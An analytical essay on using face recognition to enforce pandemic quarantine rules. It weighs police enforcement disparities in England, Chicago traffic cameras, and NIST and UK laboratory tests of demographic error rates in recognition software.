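On 18 May, the newspaper Kommersant reported that anyone could search an online database of government fines and find the names and passport details of thousands of people who had broken self-isolation rules. In June, Sobyanin promised that the city would destroy the data from Social Monitoring, although he said some use of it would remain possible in exceptional circumstances.

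### Selfie checks in Australia and Poland

South Australia and Western Australia enforced home quarantine with face recognition and GPS, and New South Wales and Victoria announced trials, according to The Australia Institute's *Government’s forced rollout of facial recognition for home quarantine needs strict limits*. Poland's home-quarantine app also verified selfies. Both checks are needed to show that someone is at home, because GPS locates only the phone and a matching selfie confirms only that the right person has it.

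A home-quarantine app that only verifies its own user does not identify passers-by. The Australia Institute, a think tank, opposed using face recognition for home quarantine. But it asked any government that went ahead to allow only this one-to-one comparison, delete the images after a set time and use them for nothing else.

A match in these apps suggests that someone is obeying quarantine, whereas a match on a street camera suggests that they have broken it. If a street camera fails to recognise a woman on the watchlist, her breach goes undetected, but if a quarantine app fails to recognise her, she comes under suspicion even though she is at home. Software that often fails to recognise people from one group would therefore leave more of their breaches undetected on the street and lead to more false accusations against them at home.

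### China's cameras and Bucheon's tracing plan

Adam and Lauradoux name China as the place where governments actually used technology like Eye'Wana. They describe a vast network of cameras, with drones, thermal cameras and face recognition, used to control people's behaviour during the pandemic. A review of testing methods, *COVID-19 Diagnosis*, reports that many Chinese cities already had cameras with face recognition and repurposed them with thermal imaging to screen people for high temperatures. This screening was meant to find people who might be ill, rather than people who had broken a rule. But *Leveraging artificial intelligence for pandemic preparedness and response* (Syrowatka, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2021) reports that the authorities also used face recognition to find people who had left isolation.

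These accounts describe the equipment more than the procedure. They do not explain whose photographs the software searched or what officials did after a match, so they cannot show whether the Chinese systems treated people equally.

In South Korea's best-known project, Bucheon, a city of more than 800,000 people near Seoul, planned to trace infections by analysing footage from 10,820 security cameras. The system would follow an infected person's movements, find their close contacts and check whether they had worn a mask. Biometric Update's *South Korea launching facial recognition CCTV pilot to trace COVID cases* reports that the science ministry granted 1.6 billion won (about $1.35 million) and the city added 500 million won. Officials wanted to relieve the tracing teams, who often worked 24-hour shifts. The system could trace up to ten people in five to ten minutes, according to Healthcare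 IT News' *South Korea to trial AI facial recognition in tracking COVID-19 cases*.

Korean tracers already used card payments, phone locations and camera footage, so face recognition would have sped up work that people were doing by hand. A city official said the system would hide the faces of everyone except the patient. Patients had to consent to face recognition, but if they refused, the software could still follow them by their clothes and silhouette. The plan also drew criticism because of a scandal over the justice ministry, which had given millions of face images to private companies without people's consent. Biometric Update's *South Korean face biometrics data-sharing scandal gets worse* reports that the newspaper Hankyoreh linked the scandal to tracing systems planned in Bucheon and in Ansan, another city in the same province.

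Bucheon planned to start using its system in January 2022, but it is unclear whether the system ever ran. In July 2026, the AI Incident Database still listed only one report about it, a news story from before the planned launch. In September 2026, the city signed an agreement with the Korea Internet & Security Agency and other partners to build a system that analyses missing people's behaviour and routes to help the police search for them, according to Edaily's *AI 에이전트로 실종자 찾는다…KISA·부천시 맞손* (2026). That project may be unrelated to the Covid system.

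### Cameras that named nobody

Some systems monitored health rules without identifying anyone. Under a decree of March 2021, cameras on French public transport counted masks, so an operator could learn, for example, that 80% of passengers on a line were wearing one. The operator could then put up signs or send staff with spare masks, but could not use the count to fine anybody. Adam and Lauradoux also mention drones flown over the beaches of Nice during lockdown, a practice French courts later restricted. If a beach is closed, a drone pilot who sees somebody on the sand knows there is probably a breach and can send an officer over.

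Syrowatka and colleagues found many companies selling similar software to shops, schools and workplaces. The software used ordinary security cameras to monitor mask wearing, distancing and hand sanitising, and sent managers a daily summary or an immediate alert. The companies chose face detection over face recognition because of privacy concerns.

How anonymous such a system is depends on what happens to the footage. In the Nizhny Novgorod region, east of Moscow, the authorities required beauty salons, barbers and other businesses to install cameras at their own expense before reopening. Luxmoore reports that the cameras were to feed a central database under the regional communications ministry, which would check whether people kept their distance. This check does not require identifying customers, but a ministry that has the recordings can run face recognition on them later. It could not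 do so if the cameras kept only a running count of people.

### Whether it changed behaviour or slowed the virus

There is little evidence that any of this worked. Syrowatka and colleagues reviewed research on machine learning in pandemics and found 183 relevant studies among 8,070 records. Only one concerned compliance with health rules, and it used travel data to estimate how much whole populations moved. They found no published study or preprint in which machine learning improved people's compliance in real time. Their examples of face recognition, including those from Russia and China, came from news reports and similar sources. However, their searches ended in May 2020, about three months after Sobyanin's announcement, and hardly anyone could have finished a careful study by then.

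Moscow's own figures do not fill the gap, because they show how many people were caught but not how many went out. If 5,000 people were in quarantine when the police reported their 200 violators, the cameras could have caught everyone who went out, if that was 4% of them, or fewer than one in ten, if it was half. Marat argues that such statistics give a false impression of success because they measure a government's work by how many violations it records.

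Infection counts are also a poor guide to whether the cameras worked. Loguinova-Yakovleva wrote on 24 March, when Russia had reported 438 cases, that the cameras were playing a key role against the virus. By 20 May, Moscow alone had more than 150,000. The epidemic might have been even worse without the cameras, but the rise suggests a limit on what they could achieve. A quarantine watchlist contains only people whom the authorities already suspect of carrying the virus, and much of the spread came from untested people.

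Fines could have made matters worse, because Human Rights Watch feared that Social Monitoring would discourage people from seeking tests or medical care. The worry is plausible, since Karabulatova was told to install the app, and then fined, only because she saw a doctor about a sore throat. If others avoided doctors for fear of a fine, health authorities would miss cases they needed to trace.

A convincing test of whether the cameras reduce quarantine breaches would need a measure of breaches that doesn't come from the cameras, such as random visits to people's homes. A city that connects its cameras one district at a time could then check whether breaches fall in each district afterward. Moscow had more than 100,000 cameras running before it issued most of its quarantine orders, so it had little opportunity to make this comparison.

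### Who could be caught

| System | Whom it looked for | What it compared them with | What followed a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow's cameras | People under quarantine orders | A watchlist of photographs | A police visit |
| Apps in Australia and Poland | People in home quarantine | Their own reference photograph | Nothing, since it showed compliance |
| Bucheon's cameras (planned) | Infected people and their contacts | Images of the infected person | Contact tracing |
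| French transport cameras | Nobody in particular | Nothing | No match was possible |

Moscow's software made a template of every face that passed its cameras, but it could identify only people on the list. From late March, nearly all Muscovites had to stay at home except for a few purposes such as buying food or medicine, and they could be fined for going out for any other reason. According to ABC News, the city did not use face recognition to enforce that general order. A healthy person who broke it could walk past the cameras without being identified, while Bykovsky received a visit within half an hour of taking out his rubbish.

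There is a good reason for this inequality, because people who may be infectious are a greater danger to others. A short watchlist also produces fewer false matches than a register of the whole population. A supporter of the cameras could still make the narrower claim that they treat everyone on the list alike. Such equal treatment would have some value if officers tend to check on some quarantined people more than others.

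Even the narrower claim is doubtful in Moscow. Marat cites an investigation by Georgy Alburov, an anti-corruption activist, who found that smart cameras did not cover the apartment buildings of Sobyanin and other senior officials in the expensive Golden Mile district. Alburov was a political opponent of these officials, but if he was right, a minister quarantined there could have gone outside without being detected by a camera at the building. Differences in photographs probably mattered too, because airport passengers had three recent pictures on file, whereas someone who fell ill at home may have had only an old passport photograph, which is harder to match.

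Officials also decided who went on the list, and the software applied whichever list it was given. In February, officials concentrated on people arriving from China. By mid-March, the orders covered people returning from any foreign country, contacts of infected people, and people with mild symptoms.

Moscow's rules on movement differed by group, and Agora's report divides residents into four categories. Civil servants, soldiers, police officers and journalists could move around the city freely. Ordinary residents had to isolate themselves at home, people over 65 could generally not go out without a special reason, and people with confirmed or suspected infections could not go out at all. Some of these distinctions follow medical risk, but the exemptions by occupation do not, since a civil servant can carry the virus as easily as a shop assistant.

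People continued to enforce the rules alongside the cameras. Agora found that most Russian regions gave a wide range of people the power to carry out checks, including medical workers, taxi drivers, volunteer patrols and members of Cossack societies, although by law only the police and the Russian Guard had such powers. Muscovites who were not on the quarantine list had little to fear from the face recognition software, but they could still be stopped in the street.

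## Whether police enforced lockdown rules unequally, and whether cameras do better

The case for automatic fines begins with premise 1, that police officers enforce health rules unequally. England and Wales kept unusually detailed records of enforcement. From March 2020, officers there could fine anyone who left home without a reasonable excuse or joined a banned gathering. These fines were called fixed penalty notices, and a person could pay one instead of facing prosecution. Officers usually recorded the person's ethnicity.

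### Who received the fines

Within weeks of lockdown starting, Liberty Investigates' *Police Forces in England and Wales up to seven times more likely* reported that, nationally, people from ethnic minorities were 54% more likely than white people to be fined. The sevenfold gap in the headline applied to particular forces. The National Police Chiefs' Council then commissioned government statisticians to examine the records. The resulting report, *Policing the Pandemic*, covers 17,039 fines from the first two months. The statisticians counted 4.0 fines per 10,000 people from ethnic minorities and 2.5 per 10,000 white people, a ratio of 1.6.

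They also found that some of the extreme local figures depended on which people were counted. North Yorkshire, which attracts many visitors, had a ratio of 5.6. That calculation compared all the county's fines with its own population, although more than half went to people who lived elsewhere, such as day trippers from Leeds. When the statisticians assigned each fine to the place where the person lived, North Yorkshire's ratio fell to 0.9. The second figure covers the county's residents, wherever they were fined, so it does not rule out that North Yorkshire's officers treated minority visitors more harshly. In Cumbria, the rate for Black people was 30 per 10,000, but this represented only three fines.

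McVie, Murray and colleagues (2023), in *Policing the Pandemic in England and Wales*, extended the count to the end of May 2021, by which time officers had issued 122,506 fines to 116,107 people. The count leaves out fines for not wearing a mask, the breach that a camera could most easily detect. These are the figures for England:

| Ethnic group | People fined | Rate per 10,000 adults | Ratio to the white rate |
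|---|---|---|---|
| White | 74,983 | 19.9 | 1 |
| Asian | 13,395 | 41.1 | 2.1 |
| Black | 9,189 | 63.8 | 3.2 |
| Mixed | 2,741 | 55.3 | 2.8 |
| Other | 2,362 | 29.2 | 1.5 |

For Black people in England, the ratio rose from 2.1 in the first lockdown to 3.6 in early 2021. In Wales, the ratio for all ethnic minorities combined fell from 4.3 to 2.4 over the same period. Even among Black adults in England, fewer than one in 150 received a fine in 14 months.

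People from poorer neighbourhoods were also more likely to be fined. People in the most deprived tenth of English neighbourhoods were 4.8 times as likely to receive a fine as people in the least deprived tenth, and in Wales the ratio was 3.0. McVie and colleagues also cite Scottish research in which 22.2% of fines went to the most deprived tenth of areas and 8.6% to the least deprived, a ratio of 2.6. The ratio had been 12.6 in Scotland's first lockdown.

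The largest gap was between age groups. In England, officers fined 106.6 of every 10,000 people aged 18 to 24 and 0.9 of every 10,000 aged 65 or over. Surveys found that young people were less likely to follow the rules, so few people would take this gap as proof of prejudice against them. The police records come with no comparable measure of how rule-breaking varied by ethnicity or deprivation.

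### How much of the gap officers caused

Leaving aside fines given to people who had broken no rule, a group's rate of fines is a product of three things:

$$\text{fines per person}=b\times n\times f$$

Here $b$ is the average number of breaches per person, $n$ is the chance that the police notice a breach, and $f$ is the chance that an officer who notices it issues a fine instead of a warning. In England, the Black-to-white ratios of these three quantities have to multiply to 3.2. Three ratios of just under 1.5 would be enough, so a large gap in fines does not require a large gap in any one of them.

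Only $f$ is purely the officer's choice, and officers had wide discretion. Under national guidance, they were supposed to engage with people, explain the rules and encourage them to comply before fining anyone. In four weeks of spring 2020, forces recorded 134,188 pandemic-related incidents, many times the number of fines. But the police had no complete record of the ethnicity of the people they dealt with, so nobody can calculate whether they let white people off more often.

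Part of the overall gap comes from age. Ethnic minorities in England are younger on average than the white population, and young people received most of the fines. McVie and colleagues give ratios by age group: 1.5 for those aged 18 to 24, 1.8 for 25 to 34, 1.2 for 35 to 44 and 2.8 for 45 and over. Weighting these by each group's share of the fines gives roughly 1.7, compared with 2.3 for all ages combined. Age may explain a good part of the difference, but a substantial gap remains.

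Geography had the opposite effect. In the first two months, police in London, Greater Manchester and the West Midlands issued about one fine per 10,000 residents, a third of the national average, and ethnic minorities live disproportionately in such cities. This lowered the national rate at which minorities were fined, so the national ratio probably understates the gap in many local areas. London had no gap at that stage.

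Housing and work affect both $b$ and $n$. A family with a garden can have friends round without a patrol seeing them, whereas people in a cramped flat may meet in a park. A parliamentary committee made this point about the young. Similarly, research with police officers suggested that ethnic minorities may have broken the rules where police could see them, and not necessarily more often. The officers may well be right, but they have an interest in saying so.

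Among people fined, 7.3% of Black recipients had a fine cancelled, against 4.8% of white recipients. This is what we would expect if officers had fined Black people on weaker grounds, but the difference may have more to do with who travelled than with race, because police cancelled a fifth of all fines given to people outside their home area and only 1.4% of the rest. In any case, removing the cancelled fines would lower the ratio for Black people only from 3.2 to about 3.1.

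Premise 1 is well supported if it means that fines fell unequally on different groups. If it means that officers' prejudice caused the inequality, it is plausible, but the lockdown figures don't prove it. The difference affects the choice of remedy, because a camera can take over the decision to fine or warn but cannot change unequal living conditions, such as whether people have a garden.

### Drivers whose speed was known

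To separate officers' decisions from people's behaviour, researchers need to know how people behaved even when the police didn't notice. The lockdown records lack this information, but phones in cars can provide it for speeding. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) uses the locations of 222,838 Florida drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft. Drivers from racial or ethnic minorities were 24 to 33% more likely to receive a speeding citation than white drivers travelling at the same speed. The researchers found no discernible difference in how the two groups drove, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025).

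This is much better evidence of unequal policing than any count of lockdown fines, although the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, warns that the finding may not hold outside Lyft or Florida. The effect is also fairly modest. If English officers had favoured white people to the same degree during lockdown, that would account for a ratio of about 1.3, leaving most of the 3.2 unexplained.

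Officers who treat all drivers alike can still contribute to unequal enforcement through where they patrol. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* covers ten American cities, where areas with 10% of the residents had between 56 and 76% of the speeding stops. The burden did not consistently fall on the same racial group. Replacing each of those patrols with a camera in the same place would preserve much of this inequality.

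### Chicago's cameras and Chicago's police

Chicago has a large traffic camera programme and a long-running dispute about police stops, so it is a good place to compare camera and police enforcement. *The Racial Composition Of Road Users, Traffic Citations, And Police Stops* (Xu, Smart and colleagues, 2024) used phone location data from about 46 million trips to estimate the racial mix of drivers on the city's streets, then compared it with the racial mix of drivers ticketed by cameras and of drivers stopped by police on those streets. According to *Study finds racial bias in traffic stops by Chicago police* (Dean, 2024), the study covered more than 700,000 tickets from roughly 160 cameras and nearly 650,000 police stops, all from 2019.

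On a street where half of the drivers were Black, Black drivers accounted for about 54% of the camera tickets and about 70% of the police stops. A Black driver was therefore about 1.2 times as likely as any other driver to get a camera ticket and about 2.3 times as likely to be stopped by police. Where half of the drivers were white, white drivers accounted for just under half of the tickets but less than 20% of the stops.

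The cameras also help to answer the old objection that police stop more Black drivers because Black drivers speed more. Michael Smart, one of the researchers, argues in the Chicago Tribune's *Black Chicago drivers more likely to be stopped by police* (2024) that if this were the main reason, the cameras should also have caught Black drivers speeding more often.

The comparison has a weakness, however, because police reports state the driver's race but camera tickets don't. According to the University of Illinois Chicago's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras*, the researchers inferred it from the neighbourhood to which the city posted each ticket. They also used home neighbourhoods to estimate the race of the drivers on the road. If a neighbourhood were half Black and its Black residents got every ticket, this method would still attribute half of the tickets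 to other drivers. Some of the close match between tickets and traffic may therefore come from the method. Chicago is highly segregated, which limits the error, and the error is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 54 and 70%. But the exact size of the cameras' own gap is uncertain.

*Police stop more Black drivers, while speed cameras issue unbiased tickets*, an article for the general public by Xu, Levinson and colleagues, calls cameras "equal opportunity ticketers". The team's figures are slightly less favourable to cameras than this suggests, and one member, Nebiyou Tilahun, has said it is unclear why Black drivers got more than their share of camera tickets. One possible explanation is differences in drivers' ages, which the team did not examine.

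The article also shows that cameras do not necessarily replace officers. Chicago's speed cameras have operated since 2013, yet police stops rose from under 200,000 in 2016 to over 570,000 in 2023. More than half of the 2023 stops were for number-plate, registration or equipment violations, which speed cameras do not cover. If a city added face recognition but kept its patrols, any bias in how its officers enforced the rules would remain.

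### Why Black neighbourhoods still received more tickets

In January 2022, two years before that study, ProPublica journalists reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Traffic cameras in Chicago disproportionately ticket Black and Latino motorists*. They sorted 3.1 million tickets by the vehicle owner's postcode. Between 2015 and 2019, households in majority-Black areas received about four tickets each, those in majority-Hispanic areas more than three, and those in majority-white areas fewer than two. The cameras were spread roughly evenly among the three kinds of neighbourhood.

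Both findings can be right, because Xu and colleagues compared tickets with the traffic passing each camera, while ProPublica compared them with the number of households. Suppose that two neighbourhoods have 1,000 drivers each and that everyone drives equally well, earning one ticket per 1,000 passes in front of a camera. If drivers from the first neighbourhood pass a camera ten times a week and drivers from the second pass one five times, the first neighbourhood gets ten tickets a week and the second gets five. The tickets are proportional to traffic, since the first neighbourhood supplies two thirds of the traffic and receives two thirds of the tickets, but its households pay twice as much in fines as those in the second.

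*Red-Light and Speed Cameras* (Sutton and Tilahun, 2022), a study for the city, found no clear difference between cameras in majority-Black and majority-white areas in tickets issued per passing vehicle, after allowing for road type and other factors. But when the researchers traced the tickets to the vehicle owners' homes, majority-Black areas received more per household. Tickets were also more common where households had more jobs and children and where fewer chain grocery stores were nearby, all of which probably mean more driving. Majority-Black areas had more tickets even after allowing for these factors, which may reflect travel that the researchers could not measure.

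The type of road also affects how many tickets a camera issues. Red-light cameras within 350 feet of a freeway made up 12.8% of the total but issued 32% of the tickets. Cameras in majority-Black areas were about twice as likely to be that close to a freeway as cameras in majority-white areas. ProPublica's reporters visited two speed cameras on roads with the same 30 mph limit. One is on a four-lane road beside a steel plant in a majority-Black neighbourhood, and in 2020 it issued 22,389 tickets for driving at least 11 mph over the limit. The other is on a two-lane street with a pedestrian island, beside a park in a whiter, richer area, and it issued five.

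The equal-treatment claim might still hold in this example. If both cameras catch every speeding car, everyone who speeds past them has the same chance of a ticket, and only how often people speed differs. But the city built the road in a way that encourages speeding. Similarly, a lockdown rule can apply equally to everyone but be harder to follow for people without gardens.

Chicago's gap also grew when the pandemic arrived. In 2020, households in majority-Black areas received more than three times as many tickets as those in majority-white areas, up from about twice as many. ProPublica attributes this to Black and Latino employees being less likely to have jobs they could do from home. People who couldn't work from home would also have passed more face recognition cameras during a lockdown, and so run a greater risk of a wrong match, although most had a lawful reason to be out.

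### How a number plate differs from a face

Chicago's results reflect where people travel more than how well a machine recognises them. Every registered car has its own plate, designed to be legible, and a reviewer can check the software's reading against the photograph. A face search ranks people by resemblance, and strangers can resemble each other closely. A plate also doesn't show the driver's race, sex or age, so there is little reason for misreadings to vary with them, but face recognition errors may. The cameras' fairly even record in Chicago is therefore no evidence that a face recognition system would identify everyone equally well.

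Traffic enforcement also doesn't require identifying the driver. The city sends the ticket to the car's registered owner, even though someone else may have been driving. To issue a mask fine, however, the system must identify the person in the picture, and people don't have to register their faces before going outdoors.

The traffic cameras are not fully automatic either. Illinois law requires people to review every event that a camera records, and in 2019 only 28% of speed-camera events and 31% of red-light events became enforceable violations. Lockdown breaches would be harder to identify than speeding, which is easy to define, because forbidden trips would have to be distinguished from permitted ones.

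Many breaches would also have happened out of a camera's view. Going by the payment figures in McVie and colleagues' report, about two thirds of the people fined in England were accused of attending an illegal gathering. Over time, police moved from watching public spaces towards breaking up gatherings and parties, and England's ethnic gap was widest in early 2021, late in that shift. A street camera might film guests arriving at a house, but officers would still have to decide which houses to visit.

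One advantage of speed cameras is that drivers get their tickets by post, which avoids a roadside encounter that could turn violent. Face recognition would have the same advantage only if fines also came by post. In Moscow, however, police went to Bykovsky's door after a face recognition match.

Persuading the people whom cameras are meant to protect is also difficult. In spring 2020, Yesberg, Jackson and Bradford imagined that police might turn to live face recognition if people tired of lockdown. Their earlier survey of Londoners had found that people accepted the technology mainly if they trusted the police to use it properly, and that this trust mattered much more than worry about crime. Someone who believes premise 1, that police enforced the rules unequally, has a reason to want officers off the street, but may be just as unwilling to let the same force run the cameras.

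## What tests show about errors by race, sex and age

Premise 4 is that the system recognises everyone equally well. To test it, researchers run the software on pictures of people whose identities they already know, count the errors and compare error rates between groups. They call a difference in these rates a demographic differential.

A system may produce many false matches but few missed matches for a particular group, or the reverse. Calling a system "biased" or "99% accurate" therefore means little without stating the type of error, the match threshold, the number of stored images and the kind of picture used.

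### *Gender Shades* and NIST's 2019 report

The best-known study in this field, *Gender Shades* (2018), tested software that labels faces as male or female rather than software that recognises people. Labelling involves no reference database or match threshold. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran three companies' programs on portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The worst program mislabelled 34.7% of the darker-skinned women, while none mislabelled more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

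People have cited such results against face recognition ever since. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) object to this in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a report for NIST, because a classifier judges a single picture, whereas recognition compares templates made from two. However, a system for issuing mask fines also includes a classifier, to detect masks, and it too might do worse on darker skin. The 34.7% error rate doesn't show how often it would fail, because a mask is much easier to see than a person's sex.

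For their own test, Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs, all from the US government, were police mugshots and pictures from immigration applications, visa applications and border crossings. The researchers used the same match threshold for everyone within each algorithm, as most real systems do. Many academic studies instead compare groups at equal false positive rates, which hides any difference in those rates.

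False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten to more than a hundred, while rates of missed matches usually differed by a factor of less than three. In the immigration photographs, the software most often mistook one person for another among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least often among people from Eastern Europe. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false positive rates, and Black and Asian Americans also had raised rates. Women had higher false positive rates than men, although sex made less difference than race. Children and elderly people had higher rates than middle-aged adults.

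Missed matches followed a different pattern. In the mugshots, the software missed white and Black people least often. In the lower-quality border-crossing pictures, it missed people born in Africa and the Caribbean more often than others, especially if they were older.

Many of these figures come from comparisons of two photographs. NIST also tested searches of a database, using one FBI collection of 1.6 million mugshots, and found higher false positive rates for Black women, according to a release quoted in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019). Not every algorithm had these higher rates, and those with the smallest differences between groups were also among the most accurate. In some highly accurate algorithms, Grother and colleagues could not detect any difference in false positive rates between groups.

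### NIST's current tests

NIST still tests new algorithms as developers submit them. *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025, compares 50 groups defined by region of birth (five), age band (five) and sex (two). Its main measure is the false match rate (FMR), the share of comparisons between two different people that the software wrongly accepts as a match. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall FMR is 3 in 100,000, then measures the FMR among people of the same region, sex and age band. It counts missed matches by comparing medium-quality airport pictures with good portraits, using a stricter threshold set for an FMR of 1 in 100,000.

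The gaps between groups remain wide in relative terms. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* reports that the false positive rate of the worst-off group is often more than 100 times that of the best-off group. But the absolute difference is often less than one percentage point, and many algorithms recognise 98 to 99% of people in every group.

The industry prefers to cite absolute error rates. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* gives an example in which the false match rate was 0.1% for Black women and 0.025% for Black men. The rate for Black women was ten times that for white men, which implies a rate of 0.01% for white men. The association notes that neither rate for Black people exceeds 0.1%.

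That may be reassuring for someone unlocking a phone, which involves one comparison. A search involves as many comparisons as there are stored images. If the comparisons are independent and $N$ images are on file, the chance of at least one false match is

$$\text{FPIR}=1-(1-\text{FMR})^N$$

If a quarantine watchlist had 2,500 people, all of the same race and sex as the passer-by, the chance of a false match based on the association's figures would be about 22% for a white man, 46% for a Black man and 92% for a Black woman. No operator would run a search at such a lenient threshold. A stricter threshold would lower all three chances, but the false-match rate for Black women could still be ten times that for white men.

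NIST warns that some search software does not work as a series of separate comparisons, so the formula does not always apply. Testing such software on real searches is the only way to find out how it treats different groups.

### The Police National Database and its replacement

The National Physical Laboratory tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan, the software that British police use to search the Police National Database. The Home Office published the results in December 2025. The testers used photographs of the same 401 volunteers as in the laboratory's test of live face recognition software, and about 180,000 custody photographs, roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups. They ran 3,513 searches for people on file and 3,914 for people who were not.

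With no threshold, the right person came first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold, the software also returns a face for everyone who is not on file. The results at four thresholds show what happens when the operator tries to prevent that:

| Group | Right person found at 0.9 | Wrong match at 0.85 | Wrong match at 0.8 | Wrong match at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 90.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
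| White women | 92.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 96.9% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% |

At a setting of 0.8, the false positive identification rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between white people and the other two groups, but the exact ratio between their rates is uncertain. The white volunteers account for roughly 1,600 searches, so their 0.04% probably represents a single false match, and a second would have halved the ratio.

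At a threshold of 0.8, nearly all the false matches of Black people involved women, whose false-match rate was 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men. At 0.9, the software made no false matches, but it missed 17% of the Black men on file and 1% of the Asian men. Raising the threshold therefore removed the inequality in false matches, which affect innocent people, but exposed an inequality in how often the software missed people the police are looking for. British police forces nevertheless lobbied to keep a lower threshold.

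The false positive rate also varied by age. At a threshold of 0.8, it was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* lists older people among those with higher error rates, but the laboratory found a lower false positive rate for them. This also seems to contradict NIST's finding about the elderly.

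The mix of ages in the database may explain this. Half of the custody photographs show people between 22 and 40, so a 25-year-old volunteer has far more lookalikes on file than a 65-year-old. NIST's current method removes this effect by comparing people only with others in their age band. The laboratory tested nobody under 12, although some health rules apply to younger children.

Cognitec told Biometric Update that later versions of its software are more accurate and much less biased. The Home Office has chosen software from another company, Idemia, for a new national service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) describes a test with the same volunteers and almost the same database as the earlier test. This time, the right person came first in every search.

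The lowest score for two pictures of the same person was also well above the highest for two different people (3,981 against 3,051). With any threshold between those numbers, the software made no errors for any group. The comparison left out one pair of identical twins among the volunteers. Their pictures scored as highly against each other as two pictures of one person usually do, although the software never misidentified one twin as the other.

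Outside that range, differences reappeared. At a threshold of 7,727, the software recognised 98.3% of Asian men but 90.2% of Black women. At a threshold of 2,010, which allows false matches in 5% of searches, the false-match rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, though the differences by race were not statistically significant at that threshold.

### Live cameras and the dispute in Essex

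Live face recognition is harder because people are walking and aren't asked to look at the camera. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, reports the laboratory's earlier test of NeoFace, the NEC software used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. According to a police summary, *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, the differences between groups were not statistically significant at some settings of the live system.

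The Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition on the street produced 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 at a threshold of 0.6, of which 2,067 were correct, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The ten false alerts are too few for a reliable comparison between groups. The police also cannot count the people on the watchlist who walked past without setting off an alert.

Essex Police used different software, Corsight's Apollo 4. The force said it would set the threshold at 0.6 or above to treat groups fairly, but that figure came from the test of NEC's software, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. In practice, the force ran the software at a threshold of 55, and then commissioned two studies of how well this worked.

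Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge had 188 actors walk past cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford. At a threshold of 55, the system recognised 50.7% of those on the watchlist. It was significantly more likely to recognise Black people than others, and it recognised men more often than women. Bland told Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, that offenders who pass the cameras are more likely to be identified if they are Black.

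False matches were extremely rare. The system misidentified six people, four of whom were Black, although Black people made up only a quarter of the actors. If race made no difference, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. This is reason to suspect a racial difference, but six people are too few to estimate its size reliably.

The National Physical Laboratory ran the same software on its video from London and Cardiff and got a more favourable result. At a threshold of 55, the software recognised 89% of the volunteers, including 94% of the Black men and 86% of the white men. This difference was not statistically significant, and the laboratory judged the software equitable at that threshold.

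The studies disagree less about race than this suggests. Black men did best in both, and a difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. The laboratory also had more Black volunteers on the day with the highest recognition rate, which probably accounts for part of the gap it found.

The difference between 89% and 51% is much larger, and nobody has fully explained it. The laboratory's video came from bright summer days, and its volunteers were told not to look down at their phones as they approached. Even so, the recognition rate varied from 84% to 93% between days. The cameras in Chelmsford may have produced worse pictures. The ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) record that the committee, which advises public services in Essex, told the police to use both studies and suggested bringing the two teams together to work out why their results differed.

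The laboratory's conclusion about false alerts also needs to be read with care. At a setting of 55, there were only seven false alerts, and the published rates imply that a single Black woman, who presumably resembles someone in the custody photographs, set off five of them. With so few people affected, the test could have detected only a very large difference between groups. Under the laboratory's criteria, a difference that is not statistically significant counts as equitable, so a system is more likely to be judged equitable in a small study than in a large one.

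At lower thresholds, there were enough false alerts to compare. The laboratory tested all three products with the same volunteers and similar databases, so it is possible to compare them at settings where they make false matches about equally often:

| Software and threshold | Everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, still photographs, 0.8 | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
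| Corsight, live video, 40 | 2.9% | 0.3% | 3.3% | 7.0% | 10.2% |
| Idemia, still photographs, 2,212 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 3.8% |

Corsight's software has much the same pattern of errors as the old Police National Database software. The police get more equal results from it largely because they set a high threshold and search a short watchlist. With 18,000 images on the watchlist and a threshold of 50, the laboratory considered the software inequitable because Black women's expected rate of false alerts was 0.27%, above the 0.1% limit that national guidance suggests. With 1,800 images, their expected rate falls to 0.027%.

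Essex Police paused its deployments after receiving the Cambridge results. According to the force's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the supplier then changed the software to reduce the disparity, so the published tests may not apply to the version now in use. In the same document, the force maintains that neither study found that the software disproportionately misidentifies people, which is hard to reconcile with Cambridge's comment about four of the six people being Black.

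The Cambridge researchers suggested a threshold below 55. A lower threshold might help to even out recognition, but the laboratory's results suggest that it would make false alerts more common and less equal. Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, calculated that at a threshold of 51 the system would recognise 1.7% more people and add 0.23% to false alarms. He thought this was not necessarily worth it. The force kept its threshold at 55.

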